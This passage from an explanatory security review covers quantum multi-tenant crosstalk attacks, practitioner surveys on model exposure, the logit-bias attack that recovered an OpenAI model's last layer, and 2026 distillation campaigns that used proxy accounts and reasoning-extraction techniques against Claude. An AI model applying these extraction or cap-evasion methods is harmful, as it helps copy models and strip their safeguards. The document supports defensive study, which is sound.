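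That is a large overhead, but running the circuits one at a time would have taken 100 runs instead of 12. Larger circuits should need fewer buffer qubits relative to their size, because a larger share of their qubits is in the interior. The test showed that the software reserves the correct qubits, but it did not measure whether the buffers protect the victims' results. Nakayama and colleagues leave that for future work, along with attacks that reach further.

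### Disturbance at a distance

Tan, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) report such an attack in *QubitHammer Attacks*. Every superconducting qubit responds most strongly to pulses of a particular frequency. The attacker sends pulses to their own qubits at the frequency and strength used for the victim's qubits. The team tried this on three 127-qubit IBM processors.

In the simplest test, the victim's qubit was idle and should have read 0. On one processor, the team tested ten victim qubits this way, each time sending one pulse to each of the other 126 qubits. Qubit 0, at the corner of the chip, read 1 in 61% of runs. Qubit 1 did so in 12%, and the other eight in at most about 4%.

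Qubit 0 was little protected by its distance from the attacking qubits. On a second processor, pulses on 36 qubits at least 13 steps away made it read 1 in 75% of runs, and pulses on 34 qubits at a distance of 17 steps did so in 74%. Buffers one qubit wide would not help against this. But when the team used all 126 other qubits on the same processor, qubit 0 read 1 in only 26% of runs, so the effect does not simply grow with the number of attacking qubits.

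The team also attacked a two-qubit search on qubits 0 and 1 from 13 steps away. They measured the damage by variational distance, which is 0 if the results have the expected probabilities and 1 if the actual and expected results don't overlap at all. The distance rose from 0.05 with two pulses per attacking qubit to 0.60 with six. Tan and colleagues report values of up to 0.837 even with dynamical decoupling, in which extra pulses on the victim's qubits cancel slow drifts.

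The attack works only if the attacker has calibrated pulses on the victim's qubit beforehand, knows roughly when the victim's circuit runs, and has permission to send custom pulses instead of standard gates. A provider can withhold that permission, although Ovaskainen and colleagues point out that some legitimate work, including quantum machine learning, uses custom pulses. A provider could also leave qubit 0 unused, if the weakness is confined to that qubit and its neighbour.

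The Osaka results don't contradict these findings, because the attacker there used ordinary CNOT gates on a different chip. Together, the two studies suggest that buffer qubits make most sense on a service that accepts only standard gates. Buffers may also work better alongside other measures. Gicev and colleagues describe an experiment on IBM hardware in which using buffers and dynamical decoupling together protected a search circuit best.

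### Choosing which circuits run together

A provider could also decide which customers' circuits to run side by side. Woods and Shyu (2026), in *Toward Secure Multitenant Quantum Computing*, ran five common types of circuit in pairs on IBM processors. They also ran each circuit alone before and after the paired runs, to distinguish crosstalk from gradual changes in the hardware.

Grover's algorithm, a quantum search, disturbed its neighbours most, and the quantum Fourier transform was especially sensitive. Circuit length may partly explain the disturbance from Grover's algorithm. Its circuits averaged about 620 two-qubit gates, compared with 41 to 80 for the other types, so they had far more opportunities to cause crosstalk.

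The patterns were fairly similar on processors of the same design. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.77 within one IBM design and 0.68 within another. Between a processor of an older design and one with a newer, different qubit layout, it was only 0.01, though the newer layout had just two trials. A provider would probably have to repeat the measurements after a major hardware change.

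Woods and Shyu propose that a scheduler choose the group of circuits with the smallest total expected interference, but they did not build or test one. The harm they measured was small. Even on the most affected processor, running four other circuits alongside the Fourier transform changed the similarity of its results to the baseline by only 0.0029, on a scale from 0 to 1. But these were ordinary circuits, and an attacker would design one to do more damage.

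A provider could scan submissions for suspicious gate patterns to catch such circuits. Gicev and colleagues describe a scanner by Sanjay Deshpande and colleagues that found every malicious circuit in its test set and wrongly flagged one harmless circuit. It took about 250 seconds per circuit, and nobody has yet shown how well it works on a real device. An attacker who knows the patterns could try to avoid them.

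Schedulers also have to watch for harm that does not involve crosstalk. Qubits on many chips can interact only with their direct neighbours, so software inserts SWAP gates to move data between distant ones. An attacker can occupy the best-connected qubits and force the victim's data to take longer routes. In a simulation that Ovaskainen and colleagues cite, the most effective arrangement increased the number of SWAP gates by a median of 25%, and each extra gate adds errors.

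### Reading a neighbour's qubit

Crosstalk can also reveal what a neighbour is doing. In *Coherence Rather Than Error Rate Governs Privacy in Multi-Tenant Quantum Computing* (Farokhi, 2026), a spy tries to learn whether a victim's qubit is 0 or 1. The spy puts an adjacent qubit into an equal superposition of 0 and 1. The coupling between the two qubits rotates the phase of the spy's qubit one way if the victim's qubit is 0 and the other way if it is 1. After a wait, the spy measures the direction of the rotation to infer the victim's value without touching the victim's qubit.

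Farokhi tested this on a 156-qubit IBM processor. For one pair of qubits, the best waiting time was about 60 microseconds. A shorter wait left the two directions too close together, and a longer one let noise blur them. The advantage Γ, which is 0 if the measurement reveals nothing and 1 if it reveals the secret completely, was then 0.35. A single measurement lets the spy guess correctly with probability (1 + Γ)/2, or 67.5%. If the victim runs the same circuit repeatedly, the number of runs needed for 99% confidence is about

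2 ln(100)/Γ²,

which is 75 for a Γ of 0.35. Customers often run a circuit a thousand times or more, so they may give the spy far more chances than that.

A provider's published error rates do not show which qubits are at risk. A spy can learn about a secret if the coupling turns the spy's qubit in a direction that depends on it, but learns nothing if noise flips the qubit at random regardless of the secret, even though the average error may be the same. At an error rate of 0.1%, the spy needs about 1,500 runs in the first case, according to Farokhi's formula, while no number of runs is enough in the second. On the IBM processor, two pairs of qubits with the same published error rate had Γ values of 0.68 and 0.20. Farokhi therefore asks providers to publish a measure of leakage as well.

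The test favoured the spy. The victim's qubit stayed idle in one state, whereas the qubits of a running classifier keep changing state. Farokhi also had to switch off two standard methods of reducing errors, because one cancels the coupling and the other works as a defence.

In that defence, the victim secretly applies one of four randomly chosen operations to each qubit before every run: nothing, a bit flip, a phase flip, or both. The victim then corrects for these operations. Averaged over the random choices, the qubits look the same to a neighbour whatever they contain. Farokhi proved that this reduces the leakage to zero if the secret affects only the state of the qubits and not the choice of gates. On the processor, the defence raised the number of runs the spy needed into the millions, though the extra gates noticeably increased the victim's errors.

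Randomising only the qubits at the edge of the victim's area adds less overhead but did not work. When the victim's circuit moved the secret from an inner qubit to the edge, the spy could read it as easily as without a defence.

The choice of gates can leak separately. Gicev and colleagues describe a method by Navnil Choudhury and colleagues that used crosstalk to identify which of 336 known circuits another user was running, with 85.7% accuracy. The method needs a database of candidate circuits, so it would be better at recognising a standard algorithm than at copying the trained angles of a private classifier.

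### Hiding the computation from the provider

Random operations protect a customer from a neighbour, but the provider receives the submitted circuit and can read it. In 2009 Anne Broadbent, Joseph Fitzsimons and Elham Kashefi published a way to hide the computation from the provider as well, called blind quantum computing. It uses a form of quantum computing in which the machine first links many qubits in a fixed grid and then measures them one by one. The angle of each measurement determines which gate the machine performs, so the customer has to hide the angles. One round goes as follows:

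1. The customer picks a secret angle θ at random from the eight multiples of π/4 between 0 and 7π/4, prepares a qubit in the state (|0⟩ + e^(iθ)|1⟩)/√2, and sends it to the provider.
2. The provider links it to the other qubits in the grid, which has the same pattern for every computation of that size.
3. The customer works out the angle φ that the computation needs next, taking earlier results into account. The customer also picks a random bit r and sends the provider the angle δ = φ + θ + rπ.
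4. The provider measures the qubit at angle δ and returns the result, 0 or 1.
5. If r is 1, the customer flips the result. The customer then uses it to work out later angles.

Suppose the computation needs φ = π/4, and the customer has picked θ = 3π/2 and r = 1. The sum φ + θ + rπ is 11π/4, which is the same direction as 3π/4, so the provider receives δ = 3π/4. Because θ is random, the provider is equally likely to receive any of the eight angles, whatever φ is. Measuring the qubit early to learn θ doesn't help the provider, because r is also random. For any φ, δ is consistent with two equally likely values of θ half a turn apart, and an equal mixture of those two states looks like a completely random qubit. The provider learns only a limit on the size of the computation.

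The protection holds however much computing power the provider has, but the customer needs a device that can prepare single qubits and a link that can carry them. Ovaskainen and colleagues point out that customers today connect to quantum computers only through ordinary networks. The trapped-ion team's small classifier has 48 rotation angles, so a blind version would need at least 48 fresh qubits per shot, or 48,000 for a thousand shots.

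Demonstrations have been far smaller. In 2012 Stefanie Barz and colleagues ran blind versions of simple algorithms on four photons. In 2024 Peter Drmota and colleagues connected a trapped-ion server to a customer's light detector by optical fibre and estimated that at most about 0.03 bits leaked per qubit. In 2025 a Harvard group performed blind gates on one and two qubits in a network of two diamond devices. These experiments show that the steps work on several kinds of hardware, but they don't show that anyone can yet run a useful classifier this way.

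Blindness suits a customer who runs a private model on someone else's machine. It doesn't make the model's answers more accurate or harder to manipulate, and it doesn't stop people from using those answers to copy the model.

### Sending a model's weights as light

A company may want a customer to use its model without seeing the weights, while the customer wants to keep the input private. Kfir Sulimany and colleagues (2024) proposed an optical protocol for this in *Quantum-Secure Multiparty Deep Learning*. It runs an ordinary neural network and does not need a quantum computer.

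The company encodes the weights of one layer in very weak laser light and sends the light to the customer. The customer's equipment combines the light with the private input and measures only as much of the light as it needs to get the layer's result. It then returns the remaining light, and the two sides repeat the process for the next layer.

Quantum mechanics prevents the customer from making a perfect copy of the light, and measuring the light disturbs it slightly. A customer who tries to learn more about the weights than the protocol allows disturbs the light more, which the company can detect when the light comes back. The returned light also reveals very little about the customer's input.

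Sulimany and colleagues calculated that a network that reads handwritten digits would be more than 96% accurate while leaking less than 0.1 bits about each weight and less than 0.001 bits about each input value. They estimate that the leak about each weight is roughly a tenth of the precision that an accurate network needs. Imperfect equipment could change these calculated limits. The leakage could also build up if a customer runs the same network many times, so the company may still need to limit the number of runs.

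The protocol has the same aim as a trusted execution environment, but it replaces trust in a chip's isolation with a physical limit on what the customer can measure.

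## Surveys and practitioners' accounts of real exposure

In the laboratory tests, the experimenters decided what attackers could see and how often they could query the model. Practitioners say they usually give outsiders less access than that. In a 2023 survey, about a third said outsiders could query their model and see its answers, while a quarter said outsiders had no access. Some security researchers conclude that most companies can manage without robust models, but their argument is weakest for systems that have to accept input from anyone.

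### What outsiders can reach

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. They recruited unpaid participants through personal contacts, social media and online communities. The anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions, and participants with several projects answered about only one project. About half of the participants had models in production.

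Participants stated whether third parties could reach four parts of their system. Those missing from the table gave another answer or none.

| Part of the system | Open to third parties | Not accessible |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
| Model parameters | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| Inputs (outsiders can query the model) | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| Outputs | 49.1% | 37.0% |

Only 4.1% of the systems surveyed gave outsiders both the parameters and a way to submit inputs, which a white-box evasion attack needs, while 34.6% gave the access needed for black-box evasion. The robust accuracy scores reported earlier are therefore based on a level of access that about one system in 25 allows. An attacker may still know a lot about a closed model, because 48.1% of participants took a model from a third party and trained it further. The attack on partly protected networks exploited the fact that the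 original model was public.

Training data can also be more exposed than it appears in the table. Among participants who kept their training data closed, 10% took more than three quarters of it from public sources, where an outsider might have tampered with it.

### Query budgets in practice

Grosse and colleagues also asked how many queries a third party could make during the whole time a model was available. They compared the answers with the number of queries needed for 11 published evasion attacks and for the model extraction attacks in 40 papers.

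| Queries | Systems that allow this many | Evasion attacks that need this many | Extraction papers that need this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| No limit | 15.6% | – | – |

Another 19.1% did not answer. Most systems allow either very few queries or an unlimited number, while most attacks need a number in between. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume attackers can do more than they can in practice.

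An attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system with no query limit. By these figures, about 24% of the systems allow at least 1,000 queries, and about 17% allow at least 100,000. Reducing the queries an attack needs from 100,000 to 1,000 would therefore bring only about another 7% of systems within reach. Operators could achieve more by setting a limit where there is none, which Grosse and colleagues consider straightforward.

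The "none" row probably includes systems that allow a few queries, because the lowest answer on the printed questionnaire was "fewer than 10". Even a few queries would be enough for a membership inference attack that needs one query per record.

Access did not measurably depend on company size or participants' knowledge of security. Grosse and colleagues suggest the business model or type of application may matter more. If so, many closed systems are closed for commercial reasons, and a company could open them when it launches a new product.

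### Gaps in the survey evidence

The survey may understate what a determined attacker can reach. Grosse and colleagues grouped clients with employees, separately from third parties, so a road-sign service open to any paying customer might count as closed. The questionnaire also called inputs to the running model "test data", which some participants may have taken to mean evaluation data. A planned question about hiding confidence scores proved too specific in trials, so the results do not show how many services return only labels.

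The participants volunteered, and most worked for companies based in Europe or North America. Grosse and colleagues give a margin of error of about 6%, but that calculation is valid only for a random sample. People who volunteer for a questionnaire about AI security may work at companies that are more careful than average.

The survey also asked participants to rate from 1 to 100 how likely they were to notice an attack, but the answers clustered around 50 and were too uninformative to use. An earlier survey of 139 practitioners, *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, found some cases of evasion and poisoning (tampering with training data). Grosse and colleagues suggest that limited access may help explain why so few incidents are known. Poor detection could also explain it, since a membership inference query can look like any other query.

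Public incident records also depend on what people notice. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) analysed 1,130 entries that journalists, users and researchers submitted to the AI Incident Database, and linked 320 of them to 47 AI vendors.

Two surveys from 2026 do not update the access figures. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* covered people's experience and the security problems they had encountered. *Security Barriers to Trustworthy AI-Driven Cyber Threat Intelligence in Finance* covered concern over attacks and trust in AI recommendations, and collected only 14 complete responses.

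### An inside account of a deployed product

Evtimov and colleagues, from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, had much more access than the outsiders in the survey. They attacked a widely used machine learning product with full knowledge of its software and models. They do not name the product or say what it was for.

They concluded that defences built into models had not substantially improved security in practice. Crude attacks, such as replacing an image outright, were more likely than carefully calculated alterations and just as hard to stop. They therefore judged defences by work factor, a principle from a 1975 paper on computer security. A good defence takes little effort from the defender and demands far more from the attacker. Examples include stopping the service after several suspicious inputs and having several models check each other's answers.

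Checking inputs worked less well, and the team found the checks less reliable and more improvised than the models they protected. One reason was a lack of data. The standard dataset for detecting fake speech had 18,000 recordings, while one for recognising spoken commands had more than 65,000. Attackers may also be able to evade a model that screens inputs, and the team did not know whether the same input could fool both that model and the main one.

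When a bad input got through, later components behaved unpredictably, which gave the attackers information about the system. Improving each model's accuracy would not have fixed the flaws in how the software combined the models.

The account includes no success rates, so readers cannot tell how much any one measure helped. It is strong evidence that serious weaknesses can lie outside the model, but it gives little indication of how common they are in other systems.

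### When a robust model is worth its cost

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most applications have no immediate need for a robust model. Robust models make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, and a company that uses one has to deal with those extra mistakes every day, whether or not anybody attacks it.

They express this as a break-even calculation. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. Suppose every attack fools the ordinary model, the robust model handles attacks as well as any other input, and all errors cost the same. The two models then do equally well if

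z = p × A.

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of inputs, z is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to break even. Actual losses are often larger. The robust CIFAR-10 models described earlier were on average 7.6 points less accurate than comparable ordinary ones, and with that loss a robust model would break even only if 8% of inputs were attacks.

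The result changes if a successful attack does more harm than an ordinary error. A borrower whom a lender approves by mistake may still repay, but a fraudster may have moved the money abroad. If 1% of inputs are attacks and the robust model loses 7.6 points of accuracy, it becomes worthwhile once a successful attack does about nine times as much harm as an ordinary error. If only one input in 1,000 is an attack, it must do about 87 times as much. Both thresholds would be higher if the robust model stopped only some of the attacks, or if the calculation included the extra cost of training.

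Companies seldom know p, the share of their model's predictions that are made on attacks. Raff and colleagues recommend estimating it by carefully checking a random sample of predictions. If an operator checks 300 and finds no attacks, p is probably below 1%, provided the checkers can recognise an attack.

Their advice also depends on finding an easier way to reduce the risk. One of their cases is a system that recognises customers by voice. Researchers fooled it by playing a specially designed sound while an impostor spoke. The attack seemed to need a room of known size and a fixed distance from the microphone. Raff and colleagues suggest accepting only devices that the customer has registered, such as a phone. An impostor then needs the customer's phone as well as the sound. If the sound always works but only one impostor in 1,000 can get the phone, the check stops 99.9% of them without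 any change to the model. The check has to identify the phone itself rather than its number, because callers can fake a number.

Raff and colleagues reviewed eight published cases and recommended robust methods in two. The cases were not a random sample. They judged the remedies by reasoning, without testing them, and also relied on judgement to rate how likely each type of attack was. They considered black-box and grey-box evasion realistic, but white-box attacks impractical for the average company, because someone with that much access usually has easier ways to cause harm.

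Their case against worrying about extraction is less convincing. They point out that a translation service with over 100 languages has about 5,000 language pairs, so copying all of them would take more effort than building a new service. But a competitor may want only one pair, and the copying campaigns reported in 2026 suggest that some attackers find extraction worthwhile.

### Systems that must accept input from anyone

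Raff and colleagues suggest preventing evasion by restricting who can get a prediction, for instance to users who provide a credit card or an access key. This is not possible for spam filters, which must classify email from anyone, or for cars that read road signs, because anyone can put stickers on the signs.

They also suggest retraining the model regularly, so that an attack stops working before the attacker benefits from it. With quarterly retraining, an attacker who needs a few hundred queries could still have weeks to use the result. The dependencies that Evtimov and colleagues found between models and later code would make more frequent retraining difficult.

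Two of the eight cases involve public input. In one, researchers studied the antivirus product Cylance and found text that its list of harmless programs relied on. When they added this text to malicious files, the product classified them as safe. Anyone could buy the software and examine it at home, so access could not be restricted. Raff and colleagues accept that robust training was one of the few workable remedies.

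The other case is Proofpoint's spam filter, which added information to the emails it processed. Attackers used this information to train a surrogate model, designed messages that fooled the surrogate, and sent them through the real filter. Raff and colleagues think no remedy was needed because other parts of the detection system still worked, but their source is Proofpoint's own response. Removing the added information would have made the filter harder to copy, though an attacker with a mailbox behind it could still have seen which messages arrived.

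A model that takes public input therefore doesn't always need to be robust, but if it isn't, the operator needs a second check that the same input cannot fool, such as the car's map. Raff and colleagues also make exceptions for governments, for high-reward targets such as banks, and for companies that supply models to others. They expect attacks on models to become more attractive as ordinary security improves, and advise every company to include robustness in its long-term plans.

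### What official guidance recommends

Official guidance favours limiting exposure but provides little evidence of how well particular limits work. The voluntary taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues draws on an extensive literature review, conversations with experts and its authors' own research. It cites more than 300 works and describes the limitations of common defences. It deliberately sets no acceptable level of risk, because this depends on the application.

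RAND's *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) is more practical. The list for running systems in RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* covers most of the six questions about exposure.

| Type of exposure | RAND's recommendation |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Strict checks on incoming data |
| Outputs | Detection of unusual or unsafe answers |
| Access | A separate token for each application, with as few privileges as possible |
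| Isolation | Firewalls, separate networks and encryption of data in use |
| Authority | Restrictions on which internal services a language model can reach |

In *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, RAND gives a short reason for each control but cites no studies alongside it. The report links controls to entries in standard lists of risks, such as "Model Inversion Attack". These entries show that security specialists take an attack seriously, but not that the control stops it.

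The list for running systems has no separate item for query limits or for returning less detailed answers, although laboratory tests have examined both. RAND's *Model Extraction* mentions query limits. It rates copying a model as fairly easy without such safeguards and the possible harm as high. Raff and colleagues rate the risk lower because they also consider whether the attacker would gain more by building a model independently, which varies by model.

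*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), US government guidance, tells organisations to obtain a threat model from the main developer of an AI system and to use it when deciding how to secure the system. A threat model describes likely attackers and what they can reach.

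## What happened to services in use

Live services provide some of the evidence missing from official guidance. After researchers used detailed scores to copy one layer of OpenAI's models, OpenAI and Google restricted their interfaces. Campaigns to copy Anthropic's Claude used thousands of accounts, and in one campaign each account made so few requests that a daily cap on each account would have made no difference. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported, based on their own figures, that they had made their models' hidden reasoning much harder to obtain.

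### Scores that revealed a layer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. Customers of OpenAI and Google could once see the probabilities of the most likely tokens. They could also use an option called logit bias to raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose, which helps keep answers in a fixed format.

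Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that these two options together exposed the model's last layer. This layer calculates each token's score as a weighted sum of a list of internal numbers. The length of the list, called the layer's width, is much smaller than the vocabulary. One version of LLaMA, for example, calculates 32,000 scores from 4,096 numbers.

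Suppose a tiny model has three tokens and a width of two. The first token's score is the first internal number, the second token's score is the second, and the third token's score is their sum. One prompt gives the scores (1, 0, 1) and another gives (0, 1, 1). The scores for any other prompt are a combination of these two lists. For example, (2, 3, 5) is twice the first list plus three times the second. An attacker who finds that every further list is a combination of the first two can tell that the width is two. For a model with a width of 2,048, the attacker needs slightly more than 2,048 lists. The attacker can also use these lists to recover the weights of the layer that produces the scores, up to a linear transformation.

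OpenAI's service showed only the top five tokens, but an attacker could use logit bias to lift four chosen tokens into the top five and compare their scores with the fifth token's. Repeating this with other tokens gave the full list of scores, four at a time. Carlini and colleagues tried the attack on five OpenAI models, with the company's permission. The table shows four of these models.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the layer |
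|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that the widths the team found were correct. The team did not copy the last layer of the GPT-3.5 models, and kept those models' widths secret at OpenAI's request. Finding the width of ada cost only a dollar but took up to two million queries. With a cap of 100 queries a day, one account would have needed up to 55 years, so the cap would have been a much bigger obstacle to this attack than the price.

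The attack recovered one layer out of many. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it to the others, and no immediate practical harm. They reported it to the affected providers before publishing, and OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. One of the team's suggestions was to forbid customers from using logit bias and probabilities in the same query, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. In 2023 OpenAI had already stopped customers from combining another pair of options.

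Withholding the probabilities would have slowed the attack but not stopped it, as with coarser outputs in the laboratory tests. With logit bias alone, the team's best method needed 3.7 queries per score instead of 0.25, about 15 times as many. Replacing logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens would have stopped the attack, but it would also have prevented some legitimate uses.

None of these changes required retraining. Developers can also disguise a trained model by adding false dimensions to its last layer. In one demonstration, this made a model with a width of 768 appear to have a width of 1,024.

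### Sixteen million exchanges with Claude

Distillation means training one model on another's answers, as a competitor does to build a surrogate. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but the major providers forbid customers from using their models' answers to train competing models.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies mainly sought Claude's skill at coding, using tools and reasoning through long tasks. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so they went through proxy services, which resell access from accounts elsewhere. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at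 once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers.

The campaigns sent 16 million exchanges through 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 per account. Under a cap of 100 a day, an account could send that many in a week. A lifetime limit of 100 per account would have been a greater obstacle, since the campaigns would have needed 160,000 accounts, but no paying customer would accept such a limit. The number of exchanges also varied widely between accounts. Anthropic says that Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, so those accounts must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each.

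Individual prompts often looked harmless, but according to Anthropic, the campaigns stood out because tens of thousands of similar prompts came from hundreds of coordinated accounts, some of which shared payment methods and timing. It identified the companies from network addresses and other data attached to the requests, and in some cases other firms had seen the same activity.

Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The update gave MiniMax a better model to learn from, although Raff and colleagues had suggested frequent retraining as a way to make attacks go out of date.

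In response, Anthropic built classifiers to recognise copying and tools to detect coordinated accounts. It also tightened the checks on accounts for education, security research and startups, which fraudsters had exploited most often. It shared warning signs with other AI companies and cloud providers.

### Larger campaigns after February

These measures did not end the copying. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, described campaigns by seven Chinese companies and attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the report's figures for three others: over 23 million for Moonshot, 12.1 million for DeepSeek and 3.4 million for Zhipu (also called Z.ai). The four companies' total is about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February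 total. Better detection may explain part of the increase, and the February and September reports cover different periods.

The report also gives the number of accounts involved in parts of three campaigns. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* covers Moonshot's campaign in more detail. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the others.

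| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day | Accounts needed under a cap of 100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 | 300 |
| Zhipu, ten days | 770,609 | 273 | 280 | 770 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Almost 3 million | Over 3,500 | 850 | 30,000 |

A cap of 100 requests a day would not have affected Moonshot's accounts, which on average sent fewer than many honest customers do. Zhipu would have needed almost three times as many accounts, and Alibaba more than eight times as many. Zhipu rotated its accounts, so each was probably busier than the average on the days it was in use.

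According to Anthropic, proxy services open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen credit cards, so higher prices may not deter them. They also use access keys stolen from real companies, which would pass an identity check. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second group of accounts. Lee's simulated campaigns used far fewer accounts, so his detection results may not carry over to networks of this size.

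Moonshot's requests would also have been hard to recognise from their content. The Next Web reports that the company forwarded its own customers' questions to Claude and displayed the answers as if its Kimi model had written them. A monitor looking for unnatural queries would therefore have missed them. Covert learning uses cryptography to disguise an attacker's queries, but Moonshot could get a similar effect by forwarding real questions. This also compromised customers' privacy. Anthropic says that exchanges relayed by Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi contained names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people.

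A company can train on Claude's answers without sending any queries of its own. According to Anthropic, proxy operators often save their users' exchanges with Claude and sell them. Usage caps on the buyer's own accounts can't prevent this.

In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which advised providers to look for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and to compare activity across model providers and cloud platforms. The first check would miss accounts that send six requests a day, but the second might find them.

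The agencies also suggested subtly changing the answers given to suspected copiers, so that the answers are less useful for training. They warned, however, that the companies already test the quality of their data to detect such countermeasures. A customer wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers and might never find out.

The law only partly protects providers. Tiwari (2026), in *Learning or Extraction?*, explains that US copyright does not protect text written by an AI, and that a provider's terms bind only the customer who accepted them, so someone who buys saved answers from a reseller may not be breaching any contract. The closest precedent concerns a company that hired a hacker to collect 43 million insurance quotes from a rival's public website. Any visitor could look up a quote, but an appeals court found that using a bot to collect more quotes than would otherwise be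 feasible could be improper. Courts have not yet decided whether copying within a provider's stated limits could also be improper. A limit on total use might therefore strengthen a provider's legal case even if attackers can easily get around it.

### Hiding the reasoning

Many recent models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Providers often hide this reasoning or show only a summary, because it can contain steps that the answer leaves out. In an internal study, OpenAI found that models trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests than models trained on summaries, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. Hiding the reasoning limits output detail, as the limits on scores did in 2024, and may reduce what a copier can learn from each query.

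Attackers found ways to make models reveal their hidden reasoning. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence of a reduction of around 90% to 99% in the data harvested by copiers. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the result as a 10- to 100-fold reduction in the number of reasoning tokens extracted.

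If a campaign of Alibaba's size lost 90% of its data, it would still have the equivalent of about 15 million exchanges, nearly as many as the three February campaigns combined, but if it lost 99%, it would have only 1.5 million. Either amount might be useful, because Anthropic found in its own research that distillation could significantly improve a model with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

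The following month, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reported that the average success rate of attacks that tried to recover reasoning from an earlier request fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, Asianet Newsable reported a fall from 22.9% to 0.9%. If attempts are independent, an attacker who would accept either kind of reasoning would have needed about two attempts per success against the old model and about 110 against the new one.

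The tests were adaptive and used automated attackers, but an average success rate can be low even when a few techniques work nearly every time. Anthropic describes a company that sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the company then used the successful ones in a larger campaign. If 0.2% of 12,000 techniques worked, an attacker would have 24 to reuse.

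OpenAI combined changes in training with classifiers, restrictions on the interface and investigations of suspicious accounts. The published figures support using training-time and deployment-time measures together, but they do not show how much each measure contributed.

A little evidence comes from the other side. unwire.hk's *美國 AI 加強反蒸餾 研究：對中國影響比想像中大 研究員指取數據或需試 10 次* (2026) repeats a Chinese news report in which a researcher at a large Chinese technology company said that getting usable data might now take ten attempts instead of one. This would fit the lower end of Anthropic's range, but the researcher is anonymous and the original report is no longer online.

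### Access levels and boundaries

A provider can also give different customers different versions of a model. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it limited the full cyber functions to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Anthropic offers one model under two names with different safeguards, Fable 5.1 for general use and Mythos 5.1 for approved users.

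The argument for such tiers is that a filter cannot reliably identify a user's purpose from a request. In September, Anthropic described researchers who used Claude to redesign toxins, work that could lead to new medicines or new weapons. Its biological filter mostly let the work through, because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons. Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users.

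Those programmes depend on checking who the users are. Before February, accounts for security researchers were among those that fraudsters exploited most, and these researchers are also obvious candidates for access to a model's full cyber functions. A weak check would give an attacker both trusted status and the less restricted version of the model.

Anthropic reports no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or the earlier Mythos Preview, neither of which the public can use. The evidence on Fable is mixed. According to Infobae, Zhipu first tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities, found its defences harder to overcome, and turned to the older Opus 4.6, which Anthropic still sold. But the NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot took significant data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

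Even if a deployed model refuses certain requests, a copy trained on its answers may still be able to fulfil them. Anthropic found that a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when its training data contained little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. OpenAI warns that a model trained on harmless programming answers may learn skills that are useful for attacks. The copy would not automatically inherit either company's safeguards.

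The provider of a hosted model can move a customer to a lower tier, close an account or tighten the filters for everyone. None of this is possible once a model's weights are public. A competitor could distil a hosted model and publish the result, so a provider that never releases weights can still lose control of some of its model's abilities.

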